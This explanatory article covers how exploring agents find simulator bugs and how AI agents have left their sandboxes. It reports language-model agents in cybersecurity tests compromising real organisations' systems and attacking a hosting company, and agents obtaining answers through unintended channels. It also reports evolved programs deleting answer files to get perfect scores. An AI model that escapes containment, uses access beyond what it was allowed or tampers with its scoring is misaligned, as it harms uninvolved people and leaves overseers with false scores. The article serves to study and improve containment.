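# Agents that exploit simulator bugs and escape sandboxes: the cases and what they show about containment

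## What is a sandbox, and what counts as getting out of one?

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit the files, tools and networks that a program inside it can reach. The idea is much older than today's artificial intelligence. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web browser, usually without access to the file system or the network.

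AI developers now put agents in sandboxes. An agent is a program that chooses actions, sees their results and chooses again. Some agents steer a simulated robot or play a game. Others run on language models and can affect more. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes agents that read codebases, call tools and execute commands with limited human oversight. Agents of both kinds have repeatedly completed their tasks in ways nobody planned, and a few have ended up on other people's computers.

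### Agents, simulators and the machines they run on

Reward is a number that scores an agent's actions. Training makes the actions that brought more reward more frequent. At the start the agent has no information about which actions those are, so it has to explore by trying actions, at random or by design, whose results are not yet known. Some designers add a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for reaching states that are new to the agent or that it predicts badly. This is what "curiosity" usually means in machine learning. A language-model agent may get no reward during a task, only a score at the end, but it still explores, for instance when it lists the contents of a folder or tries a command that may fail.

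Much exploration takes place in a simulator, a program that computes an artificial world in which an agent acts. The part that computes motion and contact is the physics engine. It represents the world through explicit equations and numerical solvers, as Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, put it, and a numerical solver gives approximate answers. (A simulator learned from data rather than written by hand is a world model.)

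Singh and colleagues point out that security engineers use "sandbox" to mean a restriction on what an untrusted program may do, while AI researchers also apply the word to simulators and even to supervised trials in the real world. The narrower security sense is the useful one here. A simulator gives a program a world to act in, and a sandbox limits what the program can touch outside that world. The quality of one doesn't guarantee the quality of the other. In a test of robot software, for example, the factory may be wholly simulated while the computer running the simulation holds a password to a real system. Singh and colleagues warn that such a credential can let effects spread beyond the modelled task.

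The machine that a sandbox runs on is the host. The kernel is the privileged software at the centre of the host's operating system, and it controls memory, files and devices. A container isolates a group of running programs but shares the host's kernel, which makes it fairly lightweight. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and normally runs its own kernel. Randal (2019), in *The Ideal Versus the Real*, a history of both techniques, places them on a spectrum and finds neither completely secure. Software inside either one still shares the host's hardware, so it has more access to the host's privileged software than a physically separate machine would. Engineers can also combine the two. For the experiments in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container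 would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

Network access is separate from the strength of these walls. An agent inside a flawless virtual machine can still log in to a stranger's server if it has an open internet connection. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which describes software for testing agents, therefore rates isolation on three axes: which tools the agent can use, how well the host is protected, and what the agent can reach over a network.

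Many of the recorded escapes happened during capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs). In a CTF the solver must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The solver is supposed to break in, so it needs to know which systems are part of the exercise.

### Three boundaries around a running robot

In an invented example, an engineer wants a simulated two-legged robot to run fast. The agent sets the force at each joint a hundred times per simulated second. Its reward is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds, which a scoring program calculates from the robot's first and last positions. Everything runs in a container on a university server. The engineer expects the agent to learn to run, but it could also score well by crossing any of three boundaries.

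The innermost consists of the rules that the engineer meant the simulated world to have. A physics engine computes a descending foot's position only at intervals, here every hundredth of a second. A foot coming down at 5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in that time, so it can go from just above the floor to 5 centimetres inside it before the engine registers contact. Suppose the engine then pushes the foot out as if the floor were a stiff spring, with a stiffness *k* of 20,000 newtons per metre. A spring compressed by *x* = 0.05 metres stores ½*kx*² = 25 joules. On a real floor, that energy would have come from the foot's motion, slowing it on the way in, but the simulated foot has not slowed. If the foot weighs 2 kilograms, it still has 25 joules of kinetic energy, so even if the engine makes no further error, it leaves the floor with about 50 joules, at 7 metres per second instead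 of 5.

The robot now gains energy from every hard step, so training will favour a gait that stamps. This is a simulator exploit, meaning behaviour that scores well because of an error or unintended rule in the simulator. The agent doesn't need to be intelligent, and simple evolutionary programs have also bred creatures that gained energy from numerical errors.

The simulated world sits inside the program that runs and scores it. An agent that crosses the boundary between them can score well without moving the robot. Suppose the agent is a language model that writes the robot's controller as code and may edit files in the container. If the simulator saves the distance to a file before the scoring program reads it, the agent can put a larger number in the file. An agent that can only output joint forces has almost no way to do this, so the boundary becomes much easier to cross once agents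 get general-purpose tools.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of the standard tests for AI agents, sorts flaws at this level into eight classes. One is excessive permissions, such as full administrative rights inside the sandbox or unrestricted internet access, which can let agents tamper with the reward as well as escape. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that agents in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's training runs obtained answers through unintended channels, so they appeared to pass tasks without having done the work. Agents also damaged the environment they ran in, which can spoil other tasks on the same infrastructure. AISI runs its testing program outside the sandbox and has it send commands in, which separates the agent from the scorer.

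The outermost boundary is the one around the machine and the network. An agent that crossed it might take processor time on the host from other people's jobs to search for a better gait. Or it might find an internet connection, guess the password of another laboratory's server and copy a finished controller from it. The robot would then run well within the rules of its simulated world, and its score would be accurate, even though the agent had stolen the controller. In a milder real case, o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI tested in 2024, got its flag through container-management software that a misconfiguration had left within reach.

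A simulator exploit has much smaller consequences than an escape because its effects normally stay inside the computer. The 25 free joules are a number in memory that disappears when the program stops. The engineer loses time and may believe a misleading score, but there is no physical danger unless someone loads the stamping controller into a real robot. An escape is any action by an agent that takes effect outside the boundary its operators intended for it, so it can affect people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Tampering with a score therefore counts as an escape only if the agent reaches outside the sandbox to do it, for example because the scoring program runs there.

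### Unintended access and break-out

Two disclosures in July 2026 show why escapes need to be divided into further categories. Both concerned cybersecurity tests, one at OpenAI and the other at Anthropic, in which the models being tested got into the systems of real organisations.

OpenAI's test environment gave the models no direct internet access. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a study of how tests of AI lose their validity, the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a shared service and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a break-out, an escape in which the agent defeats an existing barrier.

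Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected. The models treated real systems as part of a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise and compromised those of three organisations. This escape was a case of unintended access, in which the models did not have to defeat a barrier.

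Journalists disagreed on what to call the Anthropic case. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had escaped a sandbox. Axios corrected its own story and added that by Anthropic's account the models did not "escape". Both usages are defensible, since nothing escaped if the word only means breaking through a barrier. But the wider sense, which includes leaving through an unblocked route, is better for judging containment, because an intruder on a company's server does the same damage either way. The narrower terms are still useful for choosing a fix, because unintended access calls for checking that the barriers are where the operators think they are, while a break-out calls for stronger barriers.

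The distinction concerns the operators' own boundary, not what the agent does afterwards, so "unintended access" can still involve getting past other people's defences. Once on the internet, the Anthropic models did this by means that Axios describes as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Some cases fall in between. AISI built 18 test scenarios for what it calls container breakout, ranging from simple misconfigurations to kernel flaws. Leaving a management interface open is a mistake, but using it to escape a container takes some skill. A workable rule is to call an escape a break-out if the agent got around a working control, and unintended access if the control was missing or switched off. By this rule, some of AISI's scenarios are not break-outs.

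Neither label shows what the agent was trying to do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) interprets OpenAI's account as describing a search for information that would help the models cheat on the test, and Anthropic's as describing a false belief that real systems were in scope. It suggests asking whether the task and the environment specified what was off limits in any such incident. Operators can fail to tell the agent about a boundary they intend, or to enforce one they have stated.

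### Why exploring agents run in sandboxes

Agents make mistakes as they explore, and artificial environments are appealing because mistakes there are meant to do little harm. The engineer's robot may fall thousands of times before it runs, and each fall uses only a moment of computing time. Singh and colleagues list low-risk exploration among the strengths of simulators. A language-model agent might instead delete a folder or crash a server, and the sandbox is supposed to limit that damage too. When AISI released its toolkit in August 2025, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary current concern, ahead of any deliberate attack by an agent on its sandbox.

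The time and computing power needed for repeated attempts depend largely on the reset, which restores the environment to a saved state. Containers are easy to reset because, as Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, operators do not normally alter a running container but destroy it and start a new one from a stored image. Newer systems save and restore much faster. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which records only the differences between successive states and can roll an agent's environment back in under ten milliseconds, so the agent can try again almost immediately after a failure.

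However, a reset undoes changes only to the parts of the system that were saved. Chandramouli and colleagues advise operators to keep important data outside the container so that it survives when the container is replaced. Any changes an agent has made to that data survive too. Nor does a reset undo changes the agent has made to someone else's server.

The other attraction of a sandbox is that it does not depend on the agent's good behaviour. A good one should contain the agent whether it is careless, mistaken or hostile. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) separates inner protections, which training puts on an agent's behaviour, from outer protections, which are built into its environment. Rashidi argues for outer protections because even a perfectly aligned model, one whose aims are just what its makers wanted, can carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents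 the action.

That standard is demanding, especially in security testing. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* argues that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. If the task is to find a subtle flaw in well-checked cryptographic software, and the test runs on an ordinary Linux machine, getting around the container may be easier than finding the flaw. Operators also can't simply remove every connection. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, an account of Anthropic's own tests, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) note that each permission makes an agent more useful but also makes its mistakes more harmful. A sandbox for a working agent therefore has deliberate openings, and operators must secure every one of them.

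People who let agents explore in sandboxes rely on the agent's effects staying inside and on a reset being able to reverse them. One escape would not show that sandboxes are useless, so whether the known cases support that reliance depends more on how ordinary the failures were and whether anyone noticed them in time. Axios reports that in the Anthropic case, the two organisations the company managed to reach had not detected the intrusions before it told them.

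## Why does exploration turn up bugs?

A training run consists of a great many trials, some of which are likely to hit errors that the designers never thought to check for. The training method then favors whatever behavior scored well, even if the score came from exploiting a bug, because it takes account only of the score.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs. For the two-legged robot, a candidate might be a list of numbers that sets how hard each joint pushes at each moment. The search program makes small random changes to the candidates, scores each one in the simulator and selects the best as parents of the next generation. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates stamps hard enough to gain energy from the floor and outruns the rest. If the best 100 have ten offspring each, 10 candidates stamp in the next generation, 100 in the one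 after that, and all 1,000 in the third. In practice, stamping spreads more slowly because some of the random changes break the gait.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to make whatever scored well more likely. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an exploit on each trial, and every success makes the exploit ten times as likely. The first success takes a million trials on average, the second another 100,000 and the third 10,000. By the sixth, the agent has needed about 1.1 million trials, about 90% of them to reach the first success, and from then on it uses the exploit almost every time.

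Other exploits can be found without such luck. A robot that stamps a little gains a little energy, so a series of small improvements can lead from running to stamping. Chance matters most when behaviour that comes close to triggering the bug scores no better than ordinary behaviour.

### The odds of hitting a hole

If each trial independently hits a hole with probability *p*, then *n* trials all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

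1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*pn*).

If each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a bug, the chance of hitting it at least once is about 10% in 100,000 trials, about 63% in a million, and over 99.99% in ten million. A human tester who made one attempt a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to make a million attempts.

The formula overestimates the chance that a real search will find a bug, though. Trials in a training run are not independent, and once a robot has settled into a gait, its next million steps are much alike. Many bugs can also be triggered only by a particular sequence of actions. If an agent picks at random among seven actions, the chance that its next ten are the right ones is one in 7¹⁰, or about one in 282 million. To help an agent get through long sequences like this, designers often add a novelty bonus.

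### Paying an agent for novelty

With a novelty bonus in the form given by *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent's total reward is

*r* = *r*(task) + *η* · *r*(bonus),

where the weight *η* can shrink as training goes on.

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state *s*:

*r*(bonus) = *β*/√*N*(*s*).

Here *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to state *s* so far, and *β* sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is *β* on the first visit, *β*/10 on the hundredth and *β*/100 on the ten-thousandth. In a continuous world the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so designers have to treat nearby states as one.

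A different kind of bonus pays for bad predictions. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The bonus is, up to a constant, the squared distance between the prediction and what then happens:

*r*(bonus) = ‖*φ̂*(*s′*) − *φ*(*s′*)‖².

Here *φ* is an encoder that compresses a state into a short list of numbers, *φ*(*s′*) is the encoded next state, and *φ̂*(*s′*) is the prediction of it. The encoder is trained together with a second model that infers the agent's action from the states before and after it. This training favours features that the agent can affect over irrelevant scenery.

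Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues published in 2018, uses a similar formula but does not predict the future. One neural network, *f*, has random weights that never change. A second network, *f̂*, learns to reproduce the output of *f* on the states that the agent visits, and the bonus is ‖*f̂*(*s′*) − *f*(*s′*)‖². The second network matches the first well on familiar kinds of state and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the error roughly measures novelty.

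Evolutionary search has its own version. In novelty search, Lehman and Stanley dropped the task score altogether and selected candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. A candidate's score is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours on record:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ *d*(*x*, *yᵢ*).

In novelty search, the designer decides what counts as behaviour. If it is the robot's final position, an error that flings the robot over a wall gets a high novelty score, while an error that only changes how its knees bend adds nothing. Novelty search can succeed where ordinary selection gets stuck, for example in a maze where the route to the exit first leads away from it.

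### A glitch under each formula

In the robot example, a hard step makes the foot leave the floor at about 7 metres per second instead of 5. Suppose the robot takes its first hard step after 10,000 ordinary ones. If the counter records the fast rebound as a separate state, the bonus for that state is *β*, a hundred times the bonus for the ordinary one. A prediction model trained on ordinary steps predicts 5, so its squared error on speed alone is (7 − 5)² = 4, compared with nearly zero for ordinary steps. Either bonus makes the agent more likely to step hard again, even if the rebound knocked it over and it gained no distance.

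As the agent repeats the step, the count rises and the model learns to predict 7, so both bonuses fade. The agent then keeps stamping only if stamping earns reward in some other way.

Now suppose the bug is unpredictable, and the foot leaves at 7 metres per second half the time and 3 the other half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 5, which is wrong by 2 every time. The squared error therefore stays at 4 however long the model trains, and the bonus never fades.

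This is the "noisy TV" problem. In an experiment summarised by Metoyer (2026) in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Burda and colleagues put a television in front of a curious agent and let it change the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually found the task reward. ICM's encoder only partly solves this. According to *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), prediction error becomes a worse signal wherever the encoded features still contain variation that the model can't predict. Random network distillation copes better with a coin toss, because both outcomes soon become familiar, but a screen of constantly changing static would still count as new.

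Counting visits does not remove the problem either. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, consider a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display blank, and play, which keeps the display showing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. The display holds no information about the machine, but it spreads the agent's observations over more labels, so each label's count rises more slowly and the agent collects a larger total bonus. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises their count bonus skips the inspection. Rewards for surprising observations have the same effect. Because the proofs concern the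 best possible policies, they show that better training would not cure the problem, but they do not show how often a learning agent would choose play.

A curious agent can therefore keep triggering a glitch with random results long after there is nothing left to learn from it, instead of exploring elsewhere.

### Finding a glitch and keeping it

A novelty bonus helps an agent discover new behavior, but the task reward usually determines whether the agent keeps it. The stamping gait covers more ground, so it persists after the bonus is gone. A curious agent would explore a glitch that throws the robot into the air and ends the run, but training would eventually remove that behavior.

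An agent can discover an exploit early and still not end up using it. Metoyer gave agents in a small grid world three artificial needs, which grew over time and which the agents could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up or opening a door. The agents could also take an action that reset all the needs to zero. They earned a bonus equal to the fall in the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the sum started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and no agent could collect more than that from the bonus in one episode. On every layout checked, some route that solved the task (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) earned more than 0.75 in total, so the best policy was to solve it.

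Yet only 2 of 80 training runs ended with a solution, against 71 of 80 when the reset action was missing. The agents reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically after about 27,000 of 2 million steps. But of the 77 runs that reached the goal and still failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that almost random pressing already collected most of the bonus, and that these frequent small rewards drowned out the rare large one. In a further experiment with a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 runs succeeded. An agent could likewise find a rare exploit without learning to repeat it, so the tenfold gain per success in the earlier example is optimistic.

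The size of the bonus matters too. In experiments on a map of four rooms, *Position* (2024) reports that agents with a very large bonus practically ignored the task until the bonus had decayed, while agents with too small a bonus tended to get trapped in familiar areas. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that an agent's estimate of an action's value still includes old bonuses after the novelty has gone, so the agent may go back to a glitch that no longer earns any reward.

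An agent usually needs a task reward to retain a behaviour, but an exploration bonus is sometimes enough. In some video games, new scenes appear only when the player makes progress, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) found that the bonus alone could train an agent to a high score in such games. The bonus can also preserve unwanted behaviour. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier agents that stayed beside deadly hazards because such moments were rare and therefore earned a large bonus, a habit that Burda and colleagues named "dancing with skulls".

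### Curious agents as game testers

Video game companies want to find glitches before players do, and an agent can help them just by discovering one. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) tested this at the game company Electronic Arts in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built a map 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with climbable walls, elevators and gaps that a character could cross only by a series of jumps. They planted known bugs in the map and released 320 agents into it without giving them a task.

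The program rewarded agents only for visiting new places. It treated positions within 5 metres of each other as one place and gave a reward of 0.5 × (1 − *N*/500) for each visit, where *N* was the total number of visits all the agents had made to that place. This reward reaches zero at the 500th visit, whereas *β*/√*N* never does. It depends only on position, so a character that jittered at random in one spot would soon get no reward.

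Each episode lasted a minute of game time, after which the character reappeared at a place that some agent had already reached, usually a rarely visited one. If one agent got onto a roof, the roof was added to the list of visited places, and other agents could start from there even if the policy could no longer get up there.

In around 24 hours, the agents covered about 90% of the map, which had an estimated 25,000 reachable points. Agents that moved at random under the same respawn rule reached only the easy areas and failed at the complex climbs, even with extra time. At normal game speed, 320 agents would take about 1.4 billion steps in a day, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step would occur about 1,400 times.

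Gordillo and colleagues removed the collision box, the invisible shape that makes a wall solid, from one section of wall, and the agents left the map through it. The agents also ran into every surface planted to freeze a character in place. They found several other problems that the designers hadn't known about. Some agents climbed an oddly sloped corner to a platform that should have required the elevator, and entered a region that was meant to be unreachable. Others got stuck in a gap between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

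The agents could not recognise any of this as a bug. The software recorded paths that crossed a boundary and places where unusually many episodes ended, and people then looked at the recordings. The team did not report how many bugs the random agents would have exposed, so the experiment measures how much curiosity improved coverage but gives only examples of bugs the curious agents exposed.

Software testers have long done something similar without agents through fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random or randomly altered input and watching for crashes. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new parts of the program's code, then alter it further. This is close to novelty search, with code coverage in place of behaviour, and the stored inputs preserve each discovery as the list of visited places did on the game map. Bugs that cause crashes are easier to notice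 than many game bugs, since a character can reach a platform too early without crashing the game.

Other game testers have worked on recognising bugs automatically. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, describes Wuji, a 2019 system that combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. Wuji used four automatic checks derived from 1,349 real bugs, and it found three new bugs in two commercial combat games, which the developers confirmed. The survey also reports that in 2025 two cooperating curiosity-driven agents covered more of a 3D game than a single agent did.

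Since 2025, researchers have also used language models as testers, because they can predict what a game should do and report when it does something else. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) introduced TITAN, a system that found four previously unknown bugs in two commercial online games. Its developers say it detected more bugs than earlier automated methods and human testers.

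The most detailed recent test comes from the game company Riot Games. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) connected ordinary language models to an unpublished role-playing game, so the models could not have read a walkthrough. Their agent, Buddy, uses a set of commands to walk to places, talk to characters and pick things up. When something goes wrong, it reports what it expected and what it observed. Buddy could finish the main quest when told only to "win the game", and a typical run with one of the smaller models cost 69 cents.

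To measure bug-finding, Maniar and Banatt prepared 48 quests, each in two versions, one with a planted bug. The bugs included unreachable objects, misleading directions and absurdly rare items. The two best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs, or about 65%. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and Argon found 10. The agents could not read the game's source code or the list of planted bugs. A separate language model, which could read both, judged their reports, so the count of unplanned bugs in particular depends on that model's judgement.

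Buddy's exploration comes from the language model's choices and the instructions it is given, not from a novelty bonus. Developers can vary the instructions to cover more of the game. An agent told to seek heroic conquest and another told to avoid conflict completed the game by different routes.

### Does curiosity make exploits more likely?

The formulas suggest that a novelty bonus should help an agent find bugs, at least those far from its usual path. The task reward alone may be enough to lead an agent to a bug it can reach through small improvements, such as the one behind the stamping gait. The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical agents with and without a novelty bonus in a simulator with known bugs, and count the exploits that each group found and kept. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

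The closest evidence on whether exploration turns up bugs comes from Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, who trained agents on five small grid maps with no bonus, a count bonus, ICM, or a bonus for varied actions. On the largest map with a locked door, agents with the count bonus learned to reach the goal in 4 of 10 runs, and the other agents never learned to reach it. If there had been a bug behind that door, probably only the count-bonus agents would have encountered it regularly. But on a map of four connected rooms, all three bonuses lowered the average task reward, apparently because the agents spent their time exploring. The experiment measured rewards and routes on maps with no planted errors, so it provides only indirect evidence about exploits.

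A bonus can also create a new exploit, because it gives the agent a second source of reward. When Metoyer trained agents on the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 when agents could also collect a bonus by resetting their needs. Without the bonus, an agent would have had no reason to press the reset button.

Designers can adjust a bonus so that, in theory, it leaves the best policy unchanged. One such method raised the success rate of the count bonus on the large locked-door map from 4 in 10 runs to 6 in 10. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* argues that the existing methods are unsuitable for complex tasks with long episodes, where a bonus is most useful.

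The two rewards can also interact. In *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, D'Oro describes agents that learned the dungeon game NetHack from the game's reward and a bonus based on a language model's preferences among game messages. Either reward alone produced acceptable behaviour. With both, the agents learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse, but only under some wordings of the language model's prompt. Their character then hallucinated the Oracle, a figure they were supposed to find, which triggered the game's task reward. The bonus did not measure novelty, so the case is not evidence about curiosity in particular. Still, testing an agent on each reward separately can miss an exploit that appears when the two are combined.

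## Which errors in simulated worlds have evolved creatures and trained agents used?

The best-known cases come from evolutionary search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the researchers who ran them. Some describe clever, legitimate solutions. In many others, a high score came from a mistake in the simulator or the scoring program, and the researchers could usually identify the mistake.

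### Free energy from twitching

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. When he selected them for swimming, some swam unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the Euler method, which Sims's simulator used to compute motion. The method worked well for typical movements, but its errors built up when parts moved fast.

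The Euler method advances time in short steps of length *h*, and assumes that throughout a step everything keeps changing at the rate it had at the start. A weight on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong. Let *x* be the weight's distance from its resting point, *v* its velocity, and *ω* a measure of how fast it swings (2π divided by the time for one full swing). Its acceleration is −*ω*²*x*, so the method computes

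*x*(new) = *x* + *hv*

*v*(new) = *v* − *hω*²*x*.

The energy per kilogram is ½(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²), which on a real frictionless spring would never change. Inserting the new values gives

*v*(new)² + *ω*²*x*(new)² = *v*² − 2*hω*²*xv* + *h*²*ω*⁴*x*² + *ω*²*x*² + 2*hω*²*xv* + *h*²*ω*²*v*².

The two terms containing *xv* cancel, leaving (1 + *ω*²*h*²)(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²). Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + *ω*²*h*², wherever the weight is. On a graph of *v* against *ωx*, the true motion is a circle, but each Euler step moves along a tangent to the circle and so always ends outside it.

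With a time step of *h* = 0.01 seconds, a slow movement with *ω* = 1 takes about six seconds per swing and gains 0.01% in energy per step, or about 1% in a second. A twitch with *ω* = 20 swings about three times a second and gains 4% per step, so after one second its energy has grown by a factor of 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50. An engineer who tested the simulator with ordinary swimming strokes would see nothing wrong, but selection for speed would favour any creature that twitched.

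The formula may also explain why the creatures twitched small parts. For a spring of fixed stiffness, *ω* is inversely proportional to the square root of the mass, so a part with a hundredth of the mass swings ten times as fast. Sims's creatures were not weights on springs, and drag from the water would have absorbed some of the extra energy, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

### Collisions and the time step

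Sims's creatures also exploited an error in the collision code. When he selected for jumping, some evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together at a certain angle, which triggered the error and threw the whole creature into the air.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues later bred soft robots made of many small cells, which gained energy from the floor in the same way as the earlier stamping robot. Unusually, the robots' bodies determined how accurate the simulation was. To save computing time, the simulator estimated the time step it needed from the number of cells and used longer steps for smaller robots. Selection produced robots with only a few cells that vibrated quickly across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

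### A braking force of zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. The software had to stop the aircraft without putting too much stress on the pilot, the hook or the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

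He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. A computer sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each number, and in some formats a number that is too large starts again from zero. For instance, if the largest value a program can store is 65,535, a force of 65,536 units becomes 0. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. With no force recorded, the simulator calculated no stress, so a landing that would have wrecked a real aircraft received a perfect score.

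### Falling instead of walking

Some unwanted solutions don't require an error in the physics. In another of Sims's experiments, a creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snakelike movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

When a 10-metre pole topples about its base, its centre moves 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that averages 0.5 metres per second, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. The physics is correct, and the energy comes from the creature's starting height. The mistake was to reward creatures for using energy they were given at the start. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

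Peter Krcah found that correcting a score can create a new loophole. He wanted creatures that jumped, so he first rewarded the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Real jumpers about 15 centimetres tall rose about 7 centimetres, but some creatures scored well by growing into motionless towers. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures improved this score nearly tenfold, which looked like much better jumping until he watched them. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked off and fell headfirst so that the foot swung high into the air.

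### A million points in Qbert

The games that trained agents play are also simulators, and some have bugs that people did not find in decades of play. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. Each copy played the game once, and a weighted average of the best 50 became the next network. They ran the training three times for each game, using 400 processors for ten hours per run.

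In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One trained network completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million points before the time limit, without the game moving on to the next level. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of it.

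The exploit took time to appear. After two hours, none of the three training runs averaged more than 8,000 points, but by the end one averaged 263,242. Its network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games. Those eight games account for nearly the entire score, since eight games at a million points each, spread over 30, would average about 267,000.

Another Qbert agent repeatedly jumped off the platform with an enemy close behind it, and the enemy jumped after it and died. Accounts differ on whether this was a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to win another, which would mean it was playing within the rules. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game failed to count the agent's death, and call this a known bug.

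### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders gained a point when no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and seekers got the opposite score. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but got no direct reward for either.

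After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. The hiders needed 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. The team thought this would be the last new strategy.

However, after a total of 380 million games, the seekers had found a way around the locked ramps. They brought a box to one of the ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter. This worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent was not touching the ground. If the agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. A person standing on a crate cannot pull it across a room this way, because their feet push back on the crate. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the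 boxes first.

The error was a simplification in how agents moved, and shorter time steps would not have removed it. It would have been easy to miss in a smaller experiment. The standard set-up took 34 hours to play the first 132 million games, so 380 million would take about four days at the same pace. When the team trained without the randomly placed walls, the agents stopped after two or four stages of strategy and never reached box surfing, the fifth. With much smaller training batches, they did not even learn to lock up the ramps.

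Other exploits relied on the physics of contact. Packt Hub, a site for software developers, reported that hiders used it to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders also occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly, until the team added a penalty for leaving the play area.

### Programs that changed how they were scored

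None of these exploits involved tampering with the scoring program, but evolved programs with access to ordinary files have done so. GenProg repairs faulty software by making random changes to it and selecting the versions that pass the most tests. In one experiment, it had to repair a program that sorted lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order.

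In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they still didn't work. One program had deleted the answer files, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave every program full marks. The operators could have prevented this simply by keeping the answers where the programs could not change or delete them.

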